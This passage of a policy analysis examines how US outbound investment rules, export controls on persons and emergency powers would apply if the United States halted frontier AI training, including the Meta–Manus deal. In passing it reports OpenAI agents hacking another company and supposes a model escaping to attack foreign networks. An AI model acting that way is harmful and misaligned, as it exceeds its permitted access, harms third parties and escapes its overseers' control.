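BIS's civil penalties rose from $10 million in 2024 to $108 million in 2025. In fiscal year 2025, its investigations led to 65 convictions of individuals and companies, and courts imposed a total of 2,668 months of imprisonment.

The cases that BIS presents as landmarks all concern shipped products. Cadence Design Systems paid $95 million for exporting chip-design software and hardware to blacklisted Chinese organisations. Applied Materials agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million, the legal maximum, for sending chip-making equipment to a blacklisted company. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to divert $2.5 billion of servers to China.

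None of these is a case against an American for his work alone, which is what section 744.6 covers. A prosecution of an engineer under the chip branch would have been major news in an industry that withdrew staff from China within days of the October 2022 notice. BIS may still have acted against an individual under the section, since it completes dozens of civil cases a year and sends hundreds of warning letters. But there is no prominent case to deter Americans working in Beijing.

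Prosecutors have used other laws against US persons who worked for foreign companies. In September 2021, three former US intelligence and military personnel agreed to pay about $1.7 million between them to resolve charges over hacking services they provided for a company in the United Arab Emirates. Prosecutors brought the charges under the State Department's arms rules and computer-crime law.

A 2026 case is closer to ordinary software work. A US permanent resident agreed to pay $1,427,230 to settle 39 apparent violations of the sanctions on Iran, according to Mr. Sanctions' *September 10, 2026* (2026), a post on a sanctions blog. The resident had co-founded an Iranian software company in 1987 while living in Iran. Between 2019 and 2021, the resident advised the company's managers, received dividends from Iran in US bank accounts and bought property in Iran. The Treasury's Office of Foreign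 Assets Control (OFAC) worked on the case with the FBI.

The American government can therefore find and punish an individual who advises a foreign software company. But the sanctions on Iran forbid nearly all services to companies there, so officials did not have to prove what the software was for. To punish the consultant at the Beijing laboratory, they would have to prove that he knew his advice might help a weapons program or a military-intelligence service. The dividends also left records at American banks, which a salary paid in China might not.

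### The Manus affair

Butterfly Effect is the company behind Manus, an AI agent that can browse the internet and write reports on its own. It started in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). It launched Manus for overseas users in March 2025. A month later it raised $75 million at a valuation of about $500 million, in a round led by Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture firm.

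The Treasury program had been in force for less than four months when Benchmark invested in Manus. Semafor reported that by May, Treasury had asked Benchmark whether the new rules covered the investment. Benchmark and Treasury declined to comment. The answer was unclear because Manus ran largely on models that other companies had trained, and Treasury would have needed to know whether Manus had changed them enough to count as a developer.

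Manus then moved from China to Singapore. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* (2026) dates the move to June 2025. The company laid off staff in China, and by July it had closed its mainland social media accounts, according to a timeline by Caixin Global (2026). Fortune (2026) suggests that Manus moved because of the US Treasury's scrutiny and because a Singaporean company could more easily get advanced Nvidia chips.

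Treasury has announced no penalty against Benchmark for its April investment in Manus. Treasury keeps notices confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether Benchmark filed one. Rhodium Group writes that Treasury struggled to justify its review of Benchmark after Manus had moved. This is puzzling because Manus moved in June, which could not change its status when Benchmark invested, and the report Rhodium Group cites dates from early May. Treasury's difficulty may have had more to do with whether Manus developed an AI system at all.

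The move mattered more for later investors. If Chinese citizens still owned at least half of Manus, it remained a Chinese company under Part 850 wherever its offices were. If they owned less, an American investor could argue that its ties to China had ended. In December 2025 Meta bought the whole company for $2 billion. That raised less concern in Washington because the deal would put an AI company founded by Chinese engineers under American control.

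China objected instead. On 8 January 2026 a commerce ministry spokesperson said officials would examine whether the sale complied with rules on export controls, technology transfer and outbound investment. Meta said the transaction "complied fully with applicable law", according to The American Bazaar (2026).

On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, issued a one-sentence order prohibiting foreign investment in Manus and telling the parties to withdraw from the deal (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). The agency acted under a security review of foreign investment that China set up in 2021. In *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), a Beijing lawyer calls this probably the first publicly reported ban of its kind in Chinese AI. The agency thus treated the sale of a Singapore company to an American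 one as foreign investment in China.

By then Meta had owned Manus for four months and had integrated its operations (O'Melveny, 2026, *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus*). Meta complied anyway, perhaps because Chinese companies spend billions of dollars a year advertising on its platforms. In June it cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to phase the product out, while Manus's founders tried to raise $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). In August Manus told some users that it would delete any data they had created since Meta's purchase. By early September Manus was independent again under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

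The Manus affair exposes a weakness in any rule that depends on a company's nationality. Part 850 determines nationality mainly by incorporation, headquarters and ownership, and a small software company can change the first two within a few months while keeping the same engineers and knowledge. Treasury now proposes to consider where a company does its main business and who directs its management, which would have made the move to Singapore less useful unless the work and control had really left China. Beijing was willing to treat Manus as Chinese because of its origins, so it did not need new definitions.

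Washington could not easily copy that approach. American investors have to know before they sign whether a deal is legal, and people can disagree about a company's origins. An order to undo a deal also requires power over the parties. Beijing had that power because Meta had a lot to lose in China. Treasury has similar power over Benchmark, but little over a Singapore company with no American owners.

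### Foreign funds and missing evidence

Foreign funds with American backers are harder to supervise than American funds. Foley Hoag notes that a foreign company does not become a US person merely by having a US subsidiary or employees in the United States. A foreign fund's American investors may have duties under the rules, but the fund's records may be abroad. Treasury can penalise anyone, including a foreigner, who evades the rules or causes a violation, but collecting a penalty from a fund with no American assets would be harder.

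Treasury would find it difficult to prove what a fund knew, even if the fund were in San Francisco. Suppose a Beijing developer used 4 × 10^25 operations to train a model but told the fund it had used 8 × 10^24, which is below the threshold for a ban. Treasury would have to show that the fund knew the truth or should have known it. The most useful evidence, the developer's training records, would be in China, but officials could still examine the fund's emails and the questions it asked. If the fund had seen a pitch deck describing a much larger computing cluster than the reported figure would require, it would have trouble explaining why it accepted that figure.

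When an individual works abroad, officials may not have even a pitch deck as evidence. She has no investment to report, and her employer may be a Chinese company that ignores American subpoenas. A case would depend largely on her colleagues, her own messages and what she told officials when she next visited the United States. Few researchers move to Beijing in a given year, so the FBI could follow some of them closely, but it would need a reason to suspect more than ordinary commercial work.

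### Staff and budgets

The COINS Act authorised $150 million a year for the Treasury program in fiscal years 2026 and 2027, though an authorisation only permits Congress to provide the money later. Seward & Kissel's *Congress Passes Expanded Outbound Investment Controls and Broader Sanctions Authorities* calls the sum "staggering" and takes it as a sign that Treasury intends to put serious resources into enforcement. But Treasury itself requested less than $10 million and seven new staff, according to Egan and colleagues.

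The request is a better guide to what the program can do soon. By comparison, export enforcement at BIS had $87 million in fiscal 2025, and Peters still described its resources as "spread thin". The administration proposed increasing its funding by 123% for 2026.

Treasury can run the current program cheaply because investors do most of the checking and officials receive few notices. If the proposed ban ends routine notices on private AI deals, officials will have to rely more on monitoring and tips, which take more staff than reviewing notices.

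### Why large investors tend to comply

A small office can influence large funds because the funds have lawyers and want to keep their clients. A pension plan that invests in a venture fund will usually want the fund to promise to follow the law, and a public penalty would make it harder for the fund's managers to raise their next fund. Many investors and their lawyers have also consulted Treasury, though they may not have filed anything.

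These firms have also seen how large penalties can be. In June 2025, OFAC fined GVA Capital, a California venture firm, more than $215 million, the legal maximum. Export Compliance Daily's *OFAC Announces $215 Million Max Penalty for Investment Firm's Sanctions Violations* (2025) reports that GVA had knowingly managed an investment for Suleiman Kerimov, a Russian oligarch under US sanctions, and failed to comply with a subpoena. OFAC enforces sanctions rather than the outbound investment rules, but the Treasury Department administers both, and their civil penalty limits come from the same 1977 emergency-powers law.

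Self-disclosure helps a small number of investigators find more violations. Mondaq (2026) describes a recent export case as a reminder that reporting a violation promptly can still reduce the penalty, even for semiconductor shipments to China. The reduced penalty appeals most to firms and funds that expect officials to find out eventually, so self-disclosure depends on cases like Amidi's to show that violators get caught.

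The Treasury proposal would widen definitions and give officials another source of information, personal reports from American executives at foreign funds. The planned public database would make it harder for investors to claim they didn't know about the companies it names.

Employers can also enforce the rules on individuals, as chip toolmakers did in October 2022 because they had American business to protect. A Beijing laboratory that hires an American researcher has much less to lose in the United States, particularly if it is already on a blacklist, and may even hire her for her knowledge of American methods.

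## What the rules would catch if the United States halted frontier AI

The Treasury program and the export rules can stop only the activities they cover, however well officials enforce them. If Congress banned training runs of more than 10^26 operations on US soil and changed no other law, Americans' duties under both regimes would stay the same, because neither regime depends on whether the work is legal in the United States.

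The table shows six moves that people and companies might make after a US halt. The Beijing laboratory is private and has trained a model using 4 × 10^25 operations. The Paris laboratory has no Chinese ties, and none of the foreign laboratories has known military or intelligence customers.

| Move | Treasury program | Export rules on US persons | Would either stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US fund buys shares in the Beijing laboratory | Banned | Do not apply | Yes |
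| The same fund buys shares in the Paris laboratory | No duty | Do not apply | No |
| A US investor buys a Chinese developer's shares on the Hong Kong exchange | Exempt | Do not apply | No |
| A US citizen takes a job at a Hangzhou laboratory | No duty, even if she accepts shares as pay | Licence only for weapons, military-intelligence or advanced-chip work | No |
| A Chinese engineer on a US work visa goes home to a Chinese laboratory | No duty once he has left | No duty once he has left | No |
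| A US developer moves a training run to its London subsidiary | No duty | No licence for an ordinary commercial model | No |

### The Beijing purchase

A halt would probably make the fund's managers more eager to buy the Beijing shares, because it would cut the value of their American AI holdings. But a fund with American clients has a lot to lose from an illegal deal, so it would probably obey the ban.

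American money could still reach the laboratory as an ordinary loan, which Part 850 does not cover. A US bank could lend it $40 million at a fixed rate, and the laboratory could spend the money on rented computers. But if the laboratory defaulted, the bank might not be able to seize shares pledged as collateral. The US Treasury treats such a seizure as an acquisition, which the ban would cover if the bank had known what kind of company it was lending to.

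### Paris and Hong Kong

The fund could put any sum into the Paris laboratory. If it bought 60%, the laboratory would become a controlled foreign entity, but the fund's new duties would cover only the laboratory's own investments in Chinese companies. The fund could also supply directors, customers and a team hired from a halted American developer. American funds led Mistral's first three large rounds, so American investment of this kind would probably add more to frontier work abroad than any other flow of money.

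In Hong Kong, the exception for listed shares covers American banks as well as American buyers. Debevoise's *The Outbound Investment Rule* (2026) explains that a US bank underwriting a share sale may rely on the exception when a listed company issues more of the same shares. A Chinese developer already listed there could therefore hire a Wall Street bank during a halt and raise money from American funds. The exception is less certain to apply at a first listing, because the bank may receive its shares before trading opens.

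The *Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security* Act (U.S. Congress, 2025) gives the president a separate power to stop Americans from buying significant amounts of a Chinese company's shares or debt. The power applies only to companies that have knowingly engaged in significant operations in China's defence or surveillance sector, so it would not cover a developer that sells only office software, however large its models.

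### The two researchers

The US citizen can take the Hangzhou job, and she could legally help an existing Chinese company do a run of 4 × 10^25 operations. But she would break Part 850 if she rented offices and servers in Hangzhou for a new company that planned the same run.

A Chinese engineer living in San Francisco is a US person until he leaves the country. Part 850 would apply if he bought founder's shares in a Beijing start-up from his apartment, but not if he waited a week and bought them in Beijing.

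### Moving a training run to London

The London subsidiary could cause the most leakage, because one company could move a whole project there. The American parent would need to provide money, software, people and computers.

A US company could make a capital contribution to a subsidiary it already owns, which Part 850 would not cover unless the subsidiary had relevant Chinese ties.

A company could send its software, including the partly trained model, abroad over the network. This would be an export, but current rules barely restrict it. The US generally taxes companies that transfer valuable intellectual property to a foreign subsidiary, which would make the move more expensive but wouldn't prevent it.

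If the halt covered only computation on US soil, few people would have to move, because engineers in San Francisco could start, monitor and correct the London run without a licence.

The subsidiary would have the most trouble getting computers. Many of the largest AI data centres are in the United States, so it might have to wait for capacity elsewhere or accept a slower training run. The US government could therefore best stop the project through its controls on chips, rather than its rules on US persons.

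### Writing subsidiaries into the halt

American courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. In 1991 the Supreme Court heard the case of Ali Boureslan, an American who said his American employer had discriminated against him in Saudi Arabia. It ruled that the federal law on job discrimination did not protect him there, because Congress had not clearly extended it abroad. Later that year Congress amended the law to cover US citizens working abroad for American companies or American-controlled foreign companies, except where compliance would break the host country's law.

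A halt law would need similar wording. The simplest version would forbid US companies to train models above the threshold anywhere in the world and hold each parent company responsible for the entities it controls. Congress has taken a similar approach to Iran, and since 2012 US parent companies have faced penalties if their foreign subsidiaries do business with Iran that would be illegal for the parents.

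A halt law's reach over foreign subsidiaries would depend heavily on how it defined control. If it copied Part 850's majority test, the developer could sell 51% of its London subsidiary to a Gulf fund and would no longer be the subsidiary's parent. It could still keep the other 49% and license its software to the new majority owner.

To prevent this, Congress would have to restrict other dealings with foreign developers that train above the threshold, including investment, licensing and technical work. The law would amount to a new version of both existing regimes, with a test based on the size of the training run instead of the developer's ties to China. It would cover the London subsidiary, the Paris purchase and the US citizen in Hangzhou. It still would not bind the Chinese engineer after he left, or stop Mistral from training a model with French money and French staff.

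### Emergency powers

To act before Congress did, a president would probably use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the legal basis for Part 850. The president would have to declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary" threat that comes largely from abroad. The president could then block or prohibit transactions in any property in which a foreigner has an interest, including shares in a Paris laboratory.

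The president would have to identify a foreign threat to use this power. He could justify an order against investing in French training runs by citing the danger of a French company losing control of a model. The same reasoning would not justify halting a Texas run with American owners and no foreign connection, so the domestic halt would need another legal basis.

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the president cannot use IEEPA to impose tariffs. The Act lists what he may do to foreign transactions, which includes blocking and prohibiting them but not taxing them. The ruling therefore leaves the basis for investment bans largely intact.

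Chief Justice John Roberts, joined by Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, also applied the "major questions" doctrine, under which a president who claims a power of vast economic importance must point to clear authority from Congress. Roberts rejected exceptions for emergencies and, for tariffs, an exception for foreign affairs. The other three justices in the majority, all liberals, reached the same result from the ordinary meaning of the text.

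A ban on buying shares in foreign frontier developers would probably survive this reasoning, because it resembles what presidents have long done under the Act. A ban on working for them is less certain to survive, though in 2022 Treasury used IEEPA to stop Americans from selling accounting and management consulting services to anyone in Russia. An emergency order halting the whole American industry would most resemble the tariffs.

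IEEPA also does not let the president regulate the exchange of information and informational materials, or transactions ordinarily incident to travel. Treasury wrote a matching limit into Part 850. An emergency order therefore could not stop an engineer from buying a ticket to Paris, or a laboratory from publishing its methods. Treasury has long interpreted the information exception to cover only finished works, which would let it bar Americans from building a new model for a foreign client. It is unsettled whether existing model weights count as informational material. The exception does not protect some material controlled under export laws, but BIS no longer controls weights.

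Judges have taken the information exception seriously. In August 2020 President Trump used IEEPA against the video app TikTok. Partly because of the exception, a federal judge blocked the ban on new downloads in late September, hours before it was due to start. The tariffs lasted much longer. Lower courts ruled against them in 2025 but paused their own rulings, so importers kept paying until the Supreme Court decided in February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). An order against sending code to London might be blocked quickly, as the TikTok ban was, while an order against buying French shares might last longer.

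### The COINS Act's fixed list

Treasury cannot extend its outbound investment program to France under the COINS Act. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 8521* (2025), the part of the Act that governs the program, defines "country of concern" as six named countries. The Act lets Treasury add technologies but not countries, so only Congress could add France.

Treasury can also add new kinds of transaction, such as licensing agreements, but only if they contribute to the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country on the list. A licence from a halted American developer to a Paris laboratory would not meet that condition.

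Part 850 is more flexible, because the president can change its list of countries. Until the new regulations replace Part 850, he could in principle add France. Americans could then no longer invest privately in French developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The change would also affect French chip and quantum companies, because the list applies to all three sectors. A new order under IEEPA, limited to large training runs, would have fewer side effects, and the COINS Act still allows the president to issue one.

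The Act will expire in December 2032 unless Congress renews it. An IEEPA emergency can last longer because presidents can renew it every year. The first one, declared over the Iran hostage crisis, is still in force after more than four decades. But a new president could end a halt order on the first day in office.

### Export controls on people

BIS could act fastest, but the export statute lets it control Americans' work abroad only if that work relates to listed subjects, mainly weapons of mass destruction and foreign military, security or intelligence services. The list does not cover training a commercial model in Paris.

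Officials might try to apply section 744.6, which already covers support for biological weapons in every country, to frontier AI. In a notice like the one of October 2022, BIS could announce that large general models might help people design pathogens, and that Americans therefore need a licence to help train any model above 10^26 operations abroad. "Support" includes financing, so such a notice might cover the Paris investor and the parent of the London subsidiary as well as the engineers.

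The Bureau of Industry and Security made part of the necessary finding in its May 2025 policy statement, but only for China and other arms-embargoed countries. To cover France, it would have to explain why training there posed the same danger.

A court might well reject the argument, because the statute refers to *specific* weapons and a general-purpose model is not one. But the affected companies might obey while the case went on, as the chip toolmakers did in 2022.

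### How long each route takes

| Measure | Public starting point | In force | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export limits on Americans' work for Chinese chip plants | Announced 7 October 2022 | 12 October 2022 | 5 days |
| Part 850 | Executive order of 9 August 2023 | 2 January 2025 | 17 months |
| Regulations under the COINS Act | Act of 18 December 2025 | Treasury must issue them by 13 March 2027 and will set the starting date | 450 days allowed, then time to comply |

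BIS had worked on its rule before announcing it, so the table understates the time officials needed. It is a better guide to how much warning companies had, which matters more for leakage. With 17 months' warning of a ban, an investor can complete several deals, and a developer could move a project to London and perhaps finish training a model there.

Much of the difference comes from procedure. Congress exempted BIS from the usual duty to publish a proposal and take comments. The COINS Act requires Treasury to do both, and Treasury published its proposal 308 days after the Act passed. Treasury also sought comments on Part 850, because President Biden had ordered it to.

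IEEPA would have let Treasury act faster. In April 2025 President Trump used the same law to raise one tariff on Chinese goods from 34% to 84%, and the next day to 125%. An emergency order against investing in foreign frontier developers could take effect when signed, with the details to follow. The first weeks would be confusing, but a temporary freeze would give Congress time to write a proper statute. Until then, a company could move only what the order did not cover.

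### What halt advocates have proposed

Advocates of a halt have paid much more attention to chips than to money or people. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop construction of AI data centres. Sanders's office calls it "a reasonable pause" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Daly (2026) reports in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* that the ban would last until Congress passed laws to protect workers, consumers and the environment.

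The bill would also ban exports of AI chips and other computing hardware to any country without similar protections, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. The export ban would restrict the London subsidiary more than any current rule on US persons. If Britain had no similar protections, the subsidiary could not import new American chips, though it could still use chips already in the country.

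The condition would also avoid a problem with the COINS Act's fixed list, because no official would have to call France a country of concern, and France could regain access to chips by changing its laws. In a halt law, Congress could apply the same test to investment by banning investment in large training runs everywhere except in countries with a halt of their own. Part 850 already allows a similar exception, letting Treasury exempt deals involving countries with similar controls.

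In September 2026, amid calls for a pause from industry and government, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*). They use the word for systems far more capable than people, while the administration uses it for AI in general. A new Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Another bill, introduced in the House in July after OpenAI's agents hacked another company, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Under either approach, the effect on foreign subsidiaries would depend on the drafting, since a shutdown order that covered only American servers would leave a copy running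 in Dublin.

The nearest proposal on investment and staff was Senator Josh Hawley's January 2025 bill, which was meant to separate American AI from China's rather than halt it. The bill would have barred American companies from investing in Chinese AI, doing AI research in China or collaborating there with Chinese companies. It would have covered much of what section 744.6 leaves out, but again only for China.

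In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, published a draft international agreement that would ban large training runs and restrict some research in every country that joined. An engineer who moved from San Francisco to Paris would face the same ban if France had joined. The United States would need rules on its citizens' work abroad mainly for countries that refused to join.

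### Losing the lead

The most common objection to a halt in Washington, and President Trump's reason for opposing one, is that the United States is ahead of China and should stay there. Stricter rules on Americans would address only a small part of this objection. Suppose Chinese developers are eight months behind and keep their present pace. They would match the halted American laboratories after eight months, even without American money or staff. With that help, they might need only six. The controls could delay them by those two months, but could not preserve the lead through a halt of several years.

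Advocates of a halt reply that a lead has little value if nobody can control the technology, because the winner would suffer the same disaster as everyone else. They also see a halt as an opening offer to Beijing, which faces its own risks. This reply may persuade people who already think loss of control is likely, but those who think it unlikely will see a halt mainly as helping China, and investment rules won't change their minds.

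Limits on Americans investing in or working for foreign developers might still make a halt easier to defend politically. Without them, opponents could point to American engineers training Chinese models that would be illegal to train in California.

### Allied governments

Controls on investment in China cause friction with allies, and a halt would go further by requiring Americans to withdraw from the allies' own companies. Britain might see an order to stop Google DeepMind's largest training runs as the US government closing a British laboratory. It might respond as it did in the 1982 dispute over US sanctions on the Soviet gas pipeline. A 1996 European Union law forbids European companies to comply with certain US sanctions, and the EU could add a halt to the list.

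Canada used a similar law in 1997, when Walmart's Canadian stores stopped selling pyjamas made in Cuba because of the American embargo. The Canadian government began to investigate, and the pyjamas went back on sale.

Washington could reduce conflicts with foreign law by placing legal duties on American parent companies and citizens, as it already does, and by excusing a subsidiary when local law requires it to do the prohibited work. That exception would weaken the halt, because a government that wanted the work done could pass a law requiring it. Exempting countries that have their own halts would give allies a reason to cooperate instead of passing such laws.

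Officials would also need a new mandate for those negotiations, because the one in the COINS Act concerns only the listed countries. Allies would be much less willing to restrict their own companies than to restrict investment in China, particularly if they suspected that the United States wanted to protect its lead while it paused.

### Security powers and a safety purpose

Because both regimes aim to hold back rivals, not to prevent dangerous training, officials might make the wrong decisions for a halt even if Congress added France to the list. When Treasury considers exempting a deal in the national interest, it may weigh "United States' technological leadership". An American fund could argue that buying a large stake in the Paris laboratory would keep the United States influential in AI. It would have a good case under that standard, although the deal would clearly be leakage under a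 halt.

Defenders of using these powers point out that safety and security overlap, because a model that helps terrorists make a pathogen, or escapes and attacks foreign networks, is a security threat. This overlap may justify a short emergency order, but it is a poor basis for a long halt. Officials would have to defend each decision as a security measure, and judges could strike the order down if the connection to security looked weak. Beijing would also have grounds to treat the effort as another attempt to hold China back.

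Congress could avoid most of this by writing a statute with its own purpose. It could keep the useful parts of the existing regimes, such as a parent company's duty for its subsidiaries and the knowledge standard, and instruct officials to judge exemptions by their effect on dangerous training.

### Safety cooperation

Broad rules on US persons could also stop work that makes foreign models safer. Suppose an American charity and a Chinese university want to set up a joint venture to build a small model that detects deception in other models. The charity would probably have no duty under Part 850, because the model is small and has no listed use. The proposed Part 851 would make the joint venture illegal because it would develop an AI system. A halt law that forbade Americans to assist any developer above the threshold could also cover advice on testing an existing model.

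Treasury could use its exemptions, and Part 850 does not cover official US government business, including work by federal grantees. The charity might therefore be able to proceed with a federal grant, but private safety researchers would then need the government's approval to work with Chinese colleagues.

A general exception for "safety work" would be easy to abuse. Techniques that make a model follow instructions more reliably also make it a better product, so a developer could describe much of its ordinary research as safety work. Congress could instead permit only specific activities: testing finished models for dangerous abilities, reporting incidents, and checking that another country is keeping to its own halt. Americans could then inspect a data centre in Hangzhou but could not help improve the model running there.
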